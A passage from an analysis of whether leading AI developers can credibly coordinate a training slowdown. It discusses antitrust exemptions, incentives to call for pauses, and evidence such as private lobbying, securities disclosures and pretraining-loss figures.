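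A request for an exemption is hard to interpret because a developer that feared lawsuits would make one, but so would a developer that wanted an excuse to keep training while it waited for an answer. The lawsuit makes the fear easier to believe, but it does not explain why a company would need permission to slow down on its own. Altman gave up part of the excuse for continuing to train when he said that OpenAI need not wait.

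The companies may not get an antitrust exemption. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which safety standards companies may discuss. If Congress instead imposed a speed limit on all leading developers, they would not need to agree among themselves. Amodei included such limits in the legislative principles he published in November, but repeated that he thought an outright pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

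### Better evidence of what rivals believe

Ma's remark about leaders who want everyone else to slow down raises a general problem. In both of the games used earlier, a developer does better if its rival pauses, whether it pauses too (4 instead of 0) or trains (3 or 5, depending on the game, instead of 2). A company that intends to cooperate and one that intends to cheat will therefore both call for a slowdown, and a listener cannot tell them apart by the call alone.

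But the same reasoning undermines Ma's prediction that no company would slow down, since he couldn't have distinguished a company that was cheating from one that was cooperating either. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training when he spoke, and OpenAI paused some again less than two weeks later. So far he has been right that no leading developer has announced a lasting slowdown to match a competitor's.

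Public criticism is no more reliable than public support as evidence of what rivals believed. Trump was speaking less than two months before the midterm elections, and Guo was answering a question that combined a safety proposal with an accusation against his country. Gomez was competing for customers with the companies he called a cartel. Any of them might have said the same thing even if they privately believed the danger was serious. Chinese regulators warned about runaway AI in the same week that state newspapers ridiculed Americans for doing so.

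A rival can learn more from what a company asks for in private than from its public statements. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Mowshowitz described it as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. If Anthropic thought a stronger bill could pass, the draft suggests it wanted less regulation than its public statements implied. But it may have thought only a weaker bill could pass. Its private advice on which clauses to keep or drop would help show which explanation is right.

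Statements also deserve more weight when there are legal penalties for misleading people. A company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors, so its account of future spending and the risks of delay should be more reliable than a social media post. The antitrust case could produce even better evidence if it goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, which might show whether executives discussed slowing down before Amodei published his essay and what they expected their competitors to do.

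The most direct evidence would be the pace of training. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code, and proposed such figures as a measure for pacing. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Most of the faster period came before the essay, so the figure cannot show whether OpenAI slowed down afterwards, but later figures might.

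The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubted that anyone can measure the frontier. A single score can miss progress in other stages of training, and OpenAI chose both the test and when to publish. Rivals would have firmer evidence if embedded evaluators also recorded how much computing power each company used for new models, and if Chinese developers published comparable figures.
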